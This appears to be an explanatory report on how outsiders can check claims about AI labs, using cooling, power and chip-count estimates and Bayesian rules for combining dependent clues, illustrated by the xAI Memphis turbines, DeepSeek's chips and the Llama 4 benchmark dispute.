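Power lines and cooling equipment mostly set an upper limit on how much computing power a site can run. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis belonging to his company xAI, had reached one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. That was too little for the site's advertised 550,000 chips to run at full power, even in winter. Having enough cooling is a hoop test for such a claim,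 and Musk's claim failed it unless the analysts missed some equipment or misjudged its capacity. Passing would have been only weak evidence for the claim, because a company can install coolers months before its chips arrive.

### Finding a data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not even distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment is the best visual clue. Infrared images can also help, since a data centre that runs day and night may stay at nearly the same temperature.

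Large sites are easier to detect from physical traces than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing performance of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and typically needs large cooling towers or chillers. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The paper cites a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

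Low base rates make even large sites hard to identify. A 10 MW AI data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If every such data centre had one, a tower on a small building would have a likelihood ratio of about 33. But the United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, most of them small, so roughly 177,000 ordinary ones would also have a tower. An analyst can shorten the list by looking for tall cooling arrays on the ground, since ordinary buildings tend to have smaller units on the roof.

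Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. They also run all night, when most businesses are closed. Parshall measures how steadily a site draws power with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a hidden cluster running constantly would be close to 1.

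The false-match rate is uncertain. Among buildings averaging more than 50 kW, 6 out of 796 in a sample of real meters had a load factor above 0.9, compared with about 7.5 out of 492,000 in a model designed to represent the whole country. Across those 492,000 buildings, the first rate would produce about 3,700 false matches and the second about eight, few enough for inspectors to visit in a week.

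Utilities already search this way. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power entering its local lines with the power its meters recorded, and cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each illegal site used 20 to 40 kW. A journalist would need a utility's cooperation to do the same.

### From megawatts to chips

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, a figure that can be used to convert power into a number of chips. It comes from Nvidia's specifications, which give a server with eight H100s a maximum rating of 10.2 kW. That is 1.275 kW per chip, which comes to 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Pilz and Heim (2023) use the same rating in *Compute at Scale* to calculate that 20 MW could supply 15,686 chips.

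The calculation assumes that every server draws its maximum and leaves out cooling. Parshall finds that real jobs use about 80% of the rating, and that cooling adds another 30% to 110%. (Those overheads are for small sites, and large purpose-built data centres usually do better.) An investigator with a reading from the site's main meter should therefore use

number of chips = power at the meter / (rated power per chip × share of rating in use × (1 + cooling overhead))

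The estimate also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 servers are rated at about 1.5 kW per chip, but each chip does the work of more than two H100s. The table shows what a reading of 130 MW could mean if the servers run at 80% of their rating.

| Cooling adds | If the chips are H100s | If they are GB200s | H100-equivalents in those GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98,000 | 83,000 | 189,000 |
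| 60% | 80,000 | 68,000 | 154,000 |
| 110% | 61,000 | 52,000 | 117,000 |

With newer chips, the site holds fewer chips but has about twice the computing power, so a report that gives only the number of chips can make the site look more or less powerful than it is. If the servers were running at 50% of their rating when someone took the reading, every figure would rise by 60%. The same 130 MW could then support anywhere from 61,000 to 303,000 H100-equivalents, a fivefold range. A delivery record or a photograph of the servers would narrow that range considerably. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method works badly at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

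Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis data centre, allows a rough check of outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated that its computing equipment used 340 MW and had the computing power of 276,000 H100s. A 2026 announcement about Anthropic's use of the site gave figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Dividing these gives about 1.36 kW per chip, close to the published 1.3 kW. The chip count is also compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of computing power, because some of the chips are more powerful than H100s. But Epoch AI used Musk's posts as well as permits and satellite images, so the agreement is not a fully independent test.

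Even an exact count would not show what the chips were doing. Parshall reports that changes in a site's power use over time can show whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, but detecting these changes requires a meter that takes very frequent readings. Some work also uses too few chips to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to create about half of the new methods used in two leading models.

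### Counting the world's chips

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so outsiders can also estimate total production and subtract the chips whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten did this in July 2026 using data from Epoch AI.

| Group | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, without a particular company | 1.12 million |
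| Other owners, including small companies and unknown ones | 3.36 million |

They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The missing chips could equally be spread across thousands of small companies, so the gap is not evidence that such a cluster exists. A million H100s in one place would also need well over a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide.

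The limit is less useful for judging a well-known lab, because the lab could fill a secret site with chips already recorded under its name, without using any of the million missing chips. Epoch AI had traced 78% of chips to an owner but had identified the buildings housing just 15% of them. Many of the remaining chips may be in ordinary data centres, since Epoch AI had looked only for large sites.

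The evidence is weaker still when an owner deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be hard to hide. The owner could generate its own electricity, which would keep the site off the grid's meters, or put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that such a host must use five times as much power as the hidden cluster, and finds about 50 industrial sites in the United States big enough to hide 20,000 H100s. An investigator could check 50 sites, but the number of possible hosts grows quickly as the cluster shrinks, and a developer can split training among many small clusters.

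### The turbines at xAI's Memphis site

In spring 2025, campaigners used physical traces to contradict a public official. xAI had opened Colossus 1 in June 2024 and powered it partly with on-site gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents of the project, obtained aerial photographs on 9 April 2025. According to its timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the photographs showed 35 turbines, more than twice as many as anyone had disclosed.

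Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 turbines were running. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Young had been in contact with xAI. The photographs couldn't show how many were running, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. The campaigners then commissioned thermal images, which showed heat from more than 30 turbines. Willison (2025), citing The Guardian, gives the number as 33.

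If only 15 turbines were running when the camera passed, another 18 must have been hot for some other reason, perhaps because they had just shut down. Suppose the chance of that was 1%, and the chance of seeing such images if more than 30 were running was 90%. The likelihood ratio is then 90. The images date from up to two weeks after the photographs, so xAI could have started the extra turbines after Young spoke. But a later statement from the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, makes this less likely. In *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, the Chamber said that temporary turbines had powered the first phase of chips before the site was connected to the grid, and that about half of the operating turbines would keep running for the second phase.

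The campaigners were therefore very probably right about the number. They call Young's statement false in their timeline, but the images can't show whether xAI misinformed the mayor or he misunderstood. Fifteen was also the number of permanent turbines xAI was seeking a permit for, so the two figures would have been easy to confuse.

The county health department granted that permit on 2 July. In *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), the campaigners said that a satellite image from the day before still showed at least 24 turbines. The image was evidence of how many turbines were on the site, but not of how many were running. xAI later told WREG, a local television station, that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those the permit allowed.

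The thermal images were almost no help in the separate dispute over whether xAI had broken the law, where their likelihood ratio was about 1. A consultant for xAI argued that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The campaigners said the turbines needed one from the start, and appealed against the permit for the permanent turbines partly for that reason. On 15 December the county's Air Pollution Control Board rejected the appeal by six votes to one, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. xAI's lawyer had called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the department's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency had advised that temporary turbines didn't need permits. The campaigners' lawyers complained that the board had never considered the merits.

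Later events favoured the campaigners' reading of the law but did not settle the Memphis case. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* contrasts the county's position with a federal policy that the agency restated in January 2026. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected the argument that similar turbines at xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, were exempt as "mobile sources". But that plant is in another state, and the ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue.

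### DeepSeek's chips and costs

In the dispute over the Chinese lab DeepSeek, people compared numbers that measured different things. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model said training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The report put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

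After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people thought that building a leading AI lab's technology from scratch cost $5.6 million, while others thought DeepSeek was hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mix of about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and many H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

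DeepSeek gave another low figure, $294,000 for training on 512 H800s, when its paper on R1 appeared in Nature in September 2025.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on V3 | 2,048 H800s, $5.6 million | One cluster, and the rental value of one training run |
| Wang | 50,000 H100s | All the chips DeepSeek had |
| SemiAnalysis | 50,000 chips of several types, $1.6 billion | Chips shared with High-Flyer, and the cost of the servers |
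| DeepSeek on R1 | 512 H800s, $294,000 | The further training that turned V3 into R1 |

DeepSeek's and SemiAnalysis's figures could all be correct, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. The cost of one training run is therefore almost no evidence of how many chips a company has. The difference between Wang's claim and SemiAnalysis's matters more, because 50,000 H100s would imply export violations five times as large as 10,000 would.

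Outsiders can partly check the V3 figure. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at 6 × parameters × tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, that averages about 343 trillion calculations per second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's standard peak of 989 trillion, which is the same as the H100's. This is an ordinary level of efficiency, so the claim is plausible. The check still depends on DeepSeek's own count of the tokens.

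Satellite images could test only the larger claim. By the earlier formula, 50,000 H100s would need 66 to 107 MW, and a single site using that much power would be easy to see. The 2,048 H800s would need only 3 to 4 MW. But a company that rented space in several ordinary data centres would leave no distinctive trace at any of them.

In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to get round export controls through shell companies. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, which are more advanced and were also banned. The officials may have had intelligence that outsiders lack, but they did not publish it, and neither confirmed the figure of 50,000. How many chips DeepSeek has and how it got any banned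 ones remain unresolved.

### Why sensors and people fail differently

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend combining technical checks, such as power meters and devices that monitor traffic between chips, with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They describe these methods as largely independent because their weaknesses differ. For example, a meter can be faulty or its owner can tamper with it, while a whistleblower programme can fail because everyone who knows the secret is loyal. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

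The turbine dispute shows the advantage of using both kinds of evidence. If xAI had given the mayor a false number, his statement would have been false too, but that could not have made cold turbines look hot to a thermal camera. Someone in the room could have reported what xAI told him, which the camera could not record.

Physical evidence and reports from sources can still share a mistake. An analyst who buys a satellite image because of an insider's tip about a hidden site may mistake a cold-storage warehouse for a data centre. An analyst who estimates the number of chips from power use may take the chip type from a company statement that a reporter's source is also repeating. The next section gives a formula for clues that overlap in this way.

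A small site can escape detection through both leaks and heat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller facility employs fewer people and uses less power, so the absence of leaks and the absence of heat may have the same cause. Finding neither is therefore weaker evidence against a small hidden site than it would be if the two signs were independent.

Some shared errors are easy to prevent. Before telling an image analyst about a tip, an investigator can mix a picture of the suspected building with pictures of 20 similar ones and ask which, if any, look like data centres. If the analyst picks out the suspected building, the image is evidence independent of the tip.

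## Combining clues that may share a source

Investigators usually have several clues, but they can multiply the likelihood ratios together only if the clues are conditionally independent. Otherwise, they count some of the evidence twice, and a few weak clues can look like proof.

### The multiplication rule

The probability of seeing two clues, E1 and E2, is the probability of E1 multiplied by the probability of E2 given E1. This holds whether the accusation is true or false, so the ratio for both clues together is

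P(E1 and E2 | A) / P(E1 and E2 | not A) = ( P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not A) ) × ( P(E2 | A and E1) / P(E2 | not A and E1) )

The general rule is to weigh each new clue given the clues already counted. The order doesn't change the total, so an investigator can start with whichever clue is easiest to judge. If the clues are conditionally independent, E1 drops out of the last fraction, leaving E2's ordinary likelihood ratio, and the investigator can simply multiply the two clues' ratios.

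In the earlier example, a suspicious gap in test scores appeared at 60% of labs that cheat and 10% of labs that don't, a ratio of 6. Suppose the model can also recite many of the published questions, and that this clue appears at the same rates. Multiplying the two ratios gives 36, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 80%. But at honest labs, both clues tend to have the same cause, which is that copies of the test spread across the web and got into the training data. Perhaps 80% of honest labs with a score gap also have a model that recites the questions, compared with 90% of cheating labs with a gap. The second clue then has a ratio of 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1. Together the clues have a ratio of about 6.8, which raises the suspicion only to 43%.

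Two clues that often appear together are a problem if they still do so among innocent labs alone or among guilty labs alone, but not if the only reason is that guilty labs show both. With enough known cases, an investigator can check this by counting. If each clue appears at 10% of innocent labs and the two are independent, both should appear at 1% of innocent labs. In this example, the two clues appear together at 8% of them.

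An earlier clue can also make a later one stronger. Suppose an employee says that someone deleted a failed test result on 3 March, and a leaked file history shows an edit on that day. People often edit files for innocent reasons, so the history would mean little without the employee's claim. But if innocent staff edited that file on only one day in 20, and the history would show a deletion 95% of the time, then an edit on 3 March is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

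### People v. Collins

The best-known warning against multiplying dependent clues is the California Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Collins* (1968), which overturned a robbery conviction. In 1964 someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde white woman with a ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description, but the witnesses had trouble identifying them.

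The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied, and then supplied the probabilities himself.

| Trait | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

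The product is 1 in 12 million. The court objected that the prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures, and that nobody had shown that the traits were independent. For example, most bearded men also have a moustache. If 90% of them do, the 1 in 4 figure for a moustache should be 9 in 10, and the combined figure becomes 1 in 3.3 million. The figures for the bearded Black man and the interracial couple also overlap.

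Nearly all the traits also came from a single witness, John Bass. He had been unsure at the police line-up, where Malcolm Collins had no beard. If Bass was mistaken about the driver, several of the matches would fail together, and the multiplication did not account for that.

The prosecutor then committed the prosecutor's fallacy by treating 1 in 12 million as the chance that the couple were innocent. The court calculated that, even using his figures, the chance that at least one other couple matched the description was over 40%. This assumes that about 12 million couples could have been there, so the expected number of matches is one. Given that at least one couple matches, the chance that two or more do is (1 − 2/e) / (1 − 1/e), or 42%.

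### Many reports from one source

When ten news stories repeat one informant, they can never be worth more than the informant. To see why, let s₁ be the probability that the informant makes the claim if the accusation is true, and s₀ the probability if it is false. Let a be the probability that all the stories appear if the informant made the claim, and b the probability that they appear if the informant didn't. If the reporters only repeat what they heard, a and b are the same whether or not the accusation is true, and

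likelihood ratio of the stories = ( a × s₁ + b × (1 − s₁) ) / ( a × s₀ + b × (1 − s₀) )

If b is zero, a cancels and the ratio is s₁/s₀, which is the strength of the informant's evidence on its own. Any larger value of b moves the ratio towards 1.

In the earlier example of a failed safety test, the employee's account had a ratio of 4.8, and one person's retelling of it had a ratio of 3.8. If two reporters independently retell the employee's story with the same accuracy, their stories have a combined ratio of 4.7. Ten such stories have a combined ratio of 4.8, whereas multiplying ten ratios of 3.8 would give more than half a million. The second story is still slightly useful because it reduces the chance that the first reporter misheard the employee.

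A reporter who has seen the file, or spoken to someone else who saw it, adds new evidence. An investigator reading several similar articles should therefore find out what each reporter checked before counting the articles as separate evidence.

### The effective number of clues

Many clues are only partly independent. Two testers may use different questions but the same software, or two employees may have seen different documents but discussed them with each other. A simple formula exists for combining clues that are equally strong and equally correlated.

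Suppose each clue is a measurement that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and that the average of the curve is higher if the accusation is true. Let r be the correlation between any two measurements once we know whether the accusation is true. The average of n measurements then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of clues:

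**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

If each clue has a likelihood ratio of L, all n clues together have a ratio of L to the power m. The table shows this for ten clues, each with a ratio of 3.

| Correlation | Effective number of clues | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 325 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

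The effective number of independent clues cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between clues. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand clues are worth less than two independent ones. Investigators can rarely measure the correlation, so they should try several values and check whether the conclusion holds.

The formula is exact for bell curves but not for yes-or-no reports, where it can slightly overstate how many independent reports the evidence is worth. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

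#### Dependence in process tracing

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, found a larger error in a model for process tracing. Their method only requires the researcher to count the clues favouring the main explanation and those favouring its rival, not to judge how strong each clue is. The model assumes that more than half of all the evidence anyone could have found would favour the main explanation if it is right, and that half or less would if the rival is right. It gives equal weight to every share within each range, then calculates how probable the actual count is under each explanation.

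When nine of 12 clues favour the main explanation, the likelihood ratio is 20.7, just above the threshold of 20 that López and colleagues use for strong evidence. They then recalculated the ratio with every pair of clues equally correlated.

| Correlation | Exact likelihood ratio | Ratio using the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| 0.02 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.30 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

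A correlation of 0.02 is enough to bring the evidence below the threshold. At 0.30, the shortcut overstates the ratio by 43%. Correlated clues tend to favour the same explanation, so a lopsided count is less surprising than it would be if they were independent. If the available evidence were evenly split, at least nine of 12 independent clues would favour the main explanation 7.3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.30, this would happen 29.3% of the time.

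López and colleagues also show how multiplying ratios magnifies differences in judgement. Suppose a researcher has eight ordinary clues and a smoking gun in favour of an explanation, and three ordinary clues against it. A researcher who gives each ordinary clue a ratio of 5 and the smoking gun a ratio of 50 gets a combined ratio of 156,250. A colleague who uses 1.5 and 2 gets about 15. An investigator who is slightly too suspicious of a lab will probably make the same mistake in every ratio, so the investigator's judgement is another shared source of error.

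### When more agreement lowers the probability

If a shared error could have produced all the reports, further agreement can count against the accusation. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with police line-ups. Based on eyewitness experiments, it assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It then adds a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

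The table applies their model to a suspect who starts with a 50% probability of guilt, when every witness picks the suspect.

| Unanimous witnesses | No bias possible | 1 in 10,000 line-ups biased | 1 in 100 line-ups biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

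If one line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

This happens because honest witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person. Ten identifications from ten witnesses would be very unusual in a fair line-up, so the most likely explanation is that the line-up was biased, in which case the identifications are worthless. Applying the multiplication rule one witness at a time gives the same result. If the chance of bias starts at 1%, then after three identifications the fourth witness has a 54% chance of picking a guilty suspect and a 71% chance of picking an innocent one, so the fourth identification has a likelihood ratio of 0.76.

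A dissenting witness can strengthen the case. In the same model, the probability of guilt is 82% if six out of six witnesses identify the suspect, but 97% if only five do, because the one failure to identify the suspect makes it more likely that the line-up was fair. Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted any defendant whom the judges unanimously voted to condemn.

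The effect occurs only if bias produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. If nearly every witness recognised a guilty person, unanimity would not be suspicious. The model also assumes that bias affects all the witnesses or none, and that bias is equally common whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. If most biased line-ups had guilty suspects, the probability of guilt would settle above 50%.

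Outside tests of AI models can also share a source of error. Suppose even a badly weakened model would fail a task only half the time, yet ten people all report that a model failed it. They may all have downloaded the same faulty testing script. Before treating their agreement as overwhelming evidence, an investigator should have someone write a new script and run the test on a model known to be sound.

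### Whether two sources are always better than one

Philosophers have found exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis, the intuitive idea that reports from two separate sources are stronger evidence than two reports from the same source. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that two positive results from one imperfect instrument can be better evidence than one from each of two instruments.

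In their model, a reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source reports misconduct 20% of the time whatever the truth. The likelihood ratios for two reports of misconduct are

one source: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.3

two sources: ( (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2) )² = 5.1

A source that answers at random would rarely report misconduct twice, so a repeated report is evidence that the source is reliable. If reliable sources are scarce and unreliable ones seldom report misconduct, a second report from the same source strengthens the case more than a report from a different source would.

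François Claveau objected in 2013 that broken instruments don't usually give random answers. In his model, an unreliable source gives the same answer every time. With the same figures, two reports from one source then have a ratio of only 2.3, because the second adds nothing, while two reports from separate sources still have a ratio of 5.1.

In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2021) considered both models unrealistic. They assumed that reliable sources sometimes make mistakes, and that unreliable ones lean towards a positive answer but don't always give it. In their model, one source can still provide stronger evidence than two, but only if a positive report from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than one from a reliable source. This is unlikely if the source is heavily biased, because it then gives many false reports.

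The models differ mainly in how they expect an unreliable source to behave.

| Model | Reliable source | Unreliable source | Can one source beat two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and Bovens | Always right | Answers at random | Yes |
| Claveau | Always right | Always gives the same answer | No |
| Osimani and Landes | Occasionally wrong | Leans towards a positive answer | Yes, but in fewer cases |

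Claveau also considered partly independent sources and found that making them more independent sometimes weakened the evidence, but only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's way of measuring independence sometimes produced negative probabilities. These extra exceptions disappeared with a simpler measure.

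Before Landes replied, Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, had also found exceptions involving a different kind of variety, in which the reports concern different consequences of the same hypothesis. For example, an informant might have a 75% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 33% chance of being someone who confirms any allegation. Misconduct at a lab would leave each of two traces 33% of the time, and an innocent lab would have each trace 1% of the time. If the informant reports one trace, a 50% suspicion of misconduct rises to 79%. If the same informant then reports the other trace, the suspicion falls to 67%, because even a guilty lab would seldom leave both traces and the investigator should begin to suspect that the informant confirms everything.

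It helps an investigator to ask how a source would behave if it were wrong. A faulty testing script makes the same mistake every time it runs, as in Claveau's model, so using a different script is much better than rerunning the first. A careless person who guesses is closer to Hartmann and Bovens's random source, so asking the same question again a month later may be a good test. An informant with a grudge is closer to Osimani and Landes's biased source. Most shared errors in technical tests seem to recur on every run, which is a good reason to prefer a new method by default.

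### Language models and double counting

Investigators might give a language model a large pile of documents and ask how strong the evidence is. Shao and colleagues tested whether models double count in that situation. They invented 2,976 problems in which two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no question. They told the models how reliable the reports were and how much each source's reports depended on one another, so each problem had an exact answer.

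Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, double counted evidence. When a source's three reports were copies, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the prior probability.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. This improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. It also made Opus's and Sol's answers worse whenever the reports were not pure copies, because both models followed the instruction and ignored useful evidence. A second report from the same source often contains something new, so counting each source only once is too strict as a general rule for people as well.

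Real investigations don't come with exact figures for how much clues depend on one another. When Shao and colleagues supplied those figures, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 problems. When the dependence was described only in words, Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. An investigator who uses a language model this way should first work out which documents share a source, then check how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

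### The Llama 4 benchmarks

Meta released Llama 4, a family of models with published weights, in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, seemed to do extremely well on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that Maverick came second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

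Four clues soon suggested that something was wrong.

- A special version. The model on LM Arena was not the one Meta had released. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the entry's name included the word "Experimental", and Meta told The Verge that it was a version optimised for chat. The site didn't specifically forbid this, but the listing gave no warning that the results did not apply to the public model.
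- A lower rank. The released version came 32nd, according to Skila AI's *Meta's Llama 4 Topped Every Benchmark* (2026).
- Weak outside results. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* says that many independent testers got results that did not match Meta's.
- An anonymous post. Someone who claimed to work on Llama 4 wrote that leaders had suggested mixing test questions into the later stages of training, to make the scores look acceptable. The author claimed to have resigned over it, according to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

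Readers combined these clues into a general charge of cheating, which covered two accusations. One was that Meta used different versions of the model for different tests, and the other was that it trained the model on the test data. Either could be true without the other. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the second "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

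#### Which clues share a source

| Clue | Where it came from | What it shares with other clues |
|---|---|---|
| Special version | Meta's own entry on LM Arena | Nothing earlier |
| Lower rank | Votes on the same site | The special version explains the drop |
| Weak outside results | Users and independent testers | The special version explains part of the disappointment, and testers may have shared faulty software |
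| Anonymous post | A person claiming to be an employee | The author had read the weak outside results |

The anonymous author mentioned the poor results that people were already sharing on X and Reddit, so someone with no inside knowledge could have written the post to fit the news. The author's claim that a Meta vice president had resigned for the same reason was hearsay.

The outside results may not have been independent either. Al-Dahle blamed the uneven quality on the software that companies were using to run the new model, and said this software still needed fixing. If several testers used the same faulty service, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

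#### Different versions for different tests

The evidence for this accusation was strong from the start and didn't depend on combining clues. The name of the LM Arena entry and Meta's explanation to The Verge showed that at least one prominent score came from a model the public could not download. The drop to 32nd place added little evidence that the versions differed, but it suggested that the difference mattered.

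Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, confirmed the accusation in a Financial Times interview in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This suggests the practice went beyond LM Arena. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise scores.

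LeCun was a senior insider, but not an ideal witness. He was leaving to start his own company, thought large language models were a dead end, and had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may have been repeating what he had read or heard from colleagues. But he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved, which suggests some inside knowledge.

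The Decoder, Briefly, Skila AI and Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* all repeat LeCun's remarks from one interview, so together they are no stronger evidence than the interview itself. The accusation still holds up, because LeCun's account agrees with what Meta had already acknowledged about LM Arena.

#### Training on the test data

The same clues are much weaker evidence that Meta trained the model on test data. Suppose an investigator starts by giving that a 10% probability. The figures in this table are invented, and each ratio in the last column is conditional on the clues in the rows above it.

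| Clue | Likelihood ratio by itself | Likelihood ratio given the earlier clues |
|---|---|---|
| Special version | 2 | 2 |
| Lower rank | 3 | 1 |
| Weak outside results | 3 | 1.2 |
| Anonymous post | 3 | 2 |
| All four | 54 | 4.8 |

The special version has a ratio of 2 because a lab that trained on test answers might also be more willing to use other methods to make its model look better than it is.

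Once we know that Meta had entered a different version, a drop in rank is likely in either case. LM Arena also has no fixed list of answers to memorise, since visitors ask their own questions. The ratio therefore falls to about 1, although 32nd place would look suspicious to someone who knew only that the model had excellent published scores.

Outsiders might get weak results 90% of the time if Meta had trained on test data and 30% of the time if it hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. But if Meta had chosen its best version for each test, outsiders would probably get weak results even without training on test data. Raising the 30% to 75% to account for this lowers the ratio to 1.2.

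We can reuse the estimates from the Pangu case for the anonymous post, a 50% chance of a post if the accusation is true and an 18% chance of an invented one if it is false. Public anger about Llama 4 gave people more reason to invent a story, and the bad results gave them material. If this raises the chance of an invented post to 25%, the ratio is 2.

Multiplying the ratios in the middle column would raise the probability from 10% to 86%. Weighing each clue in light of the earlier ones raises it only to 35%. Most of the difference arises because the special version explains two of the other clues without any training on test data.

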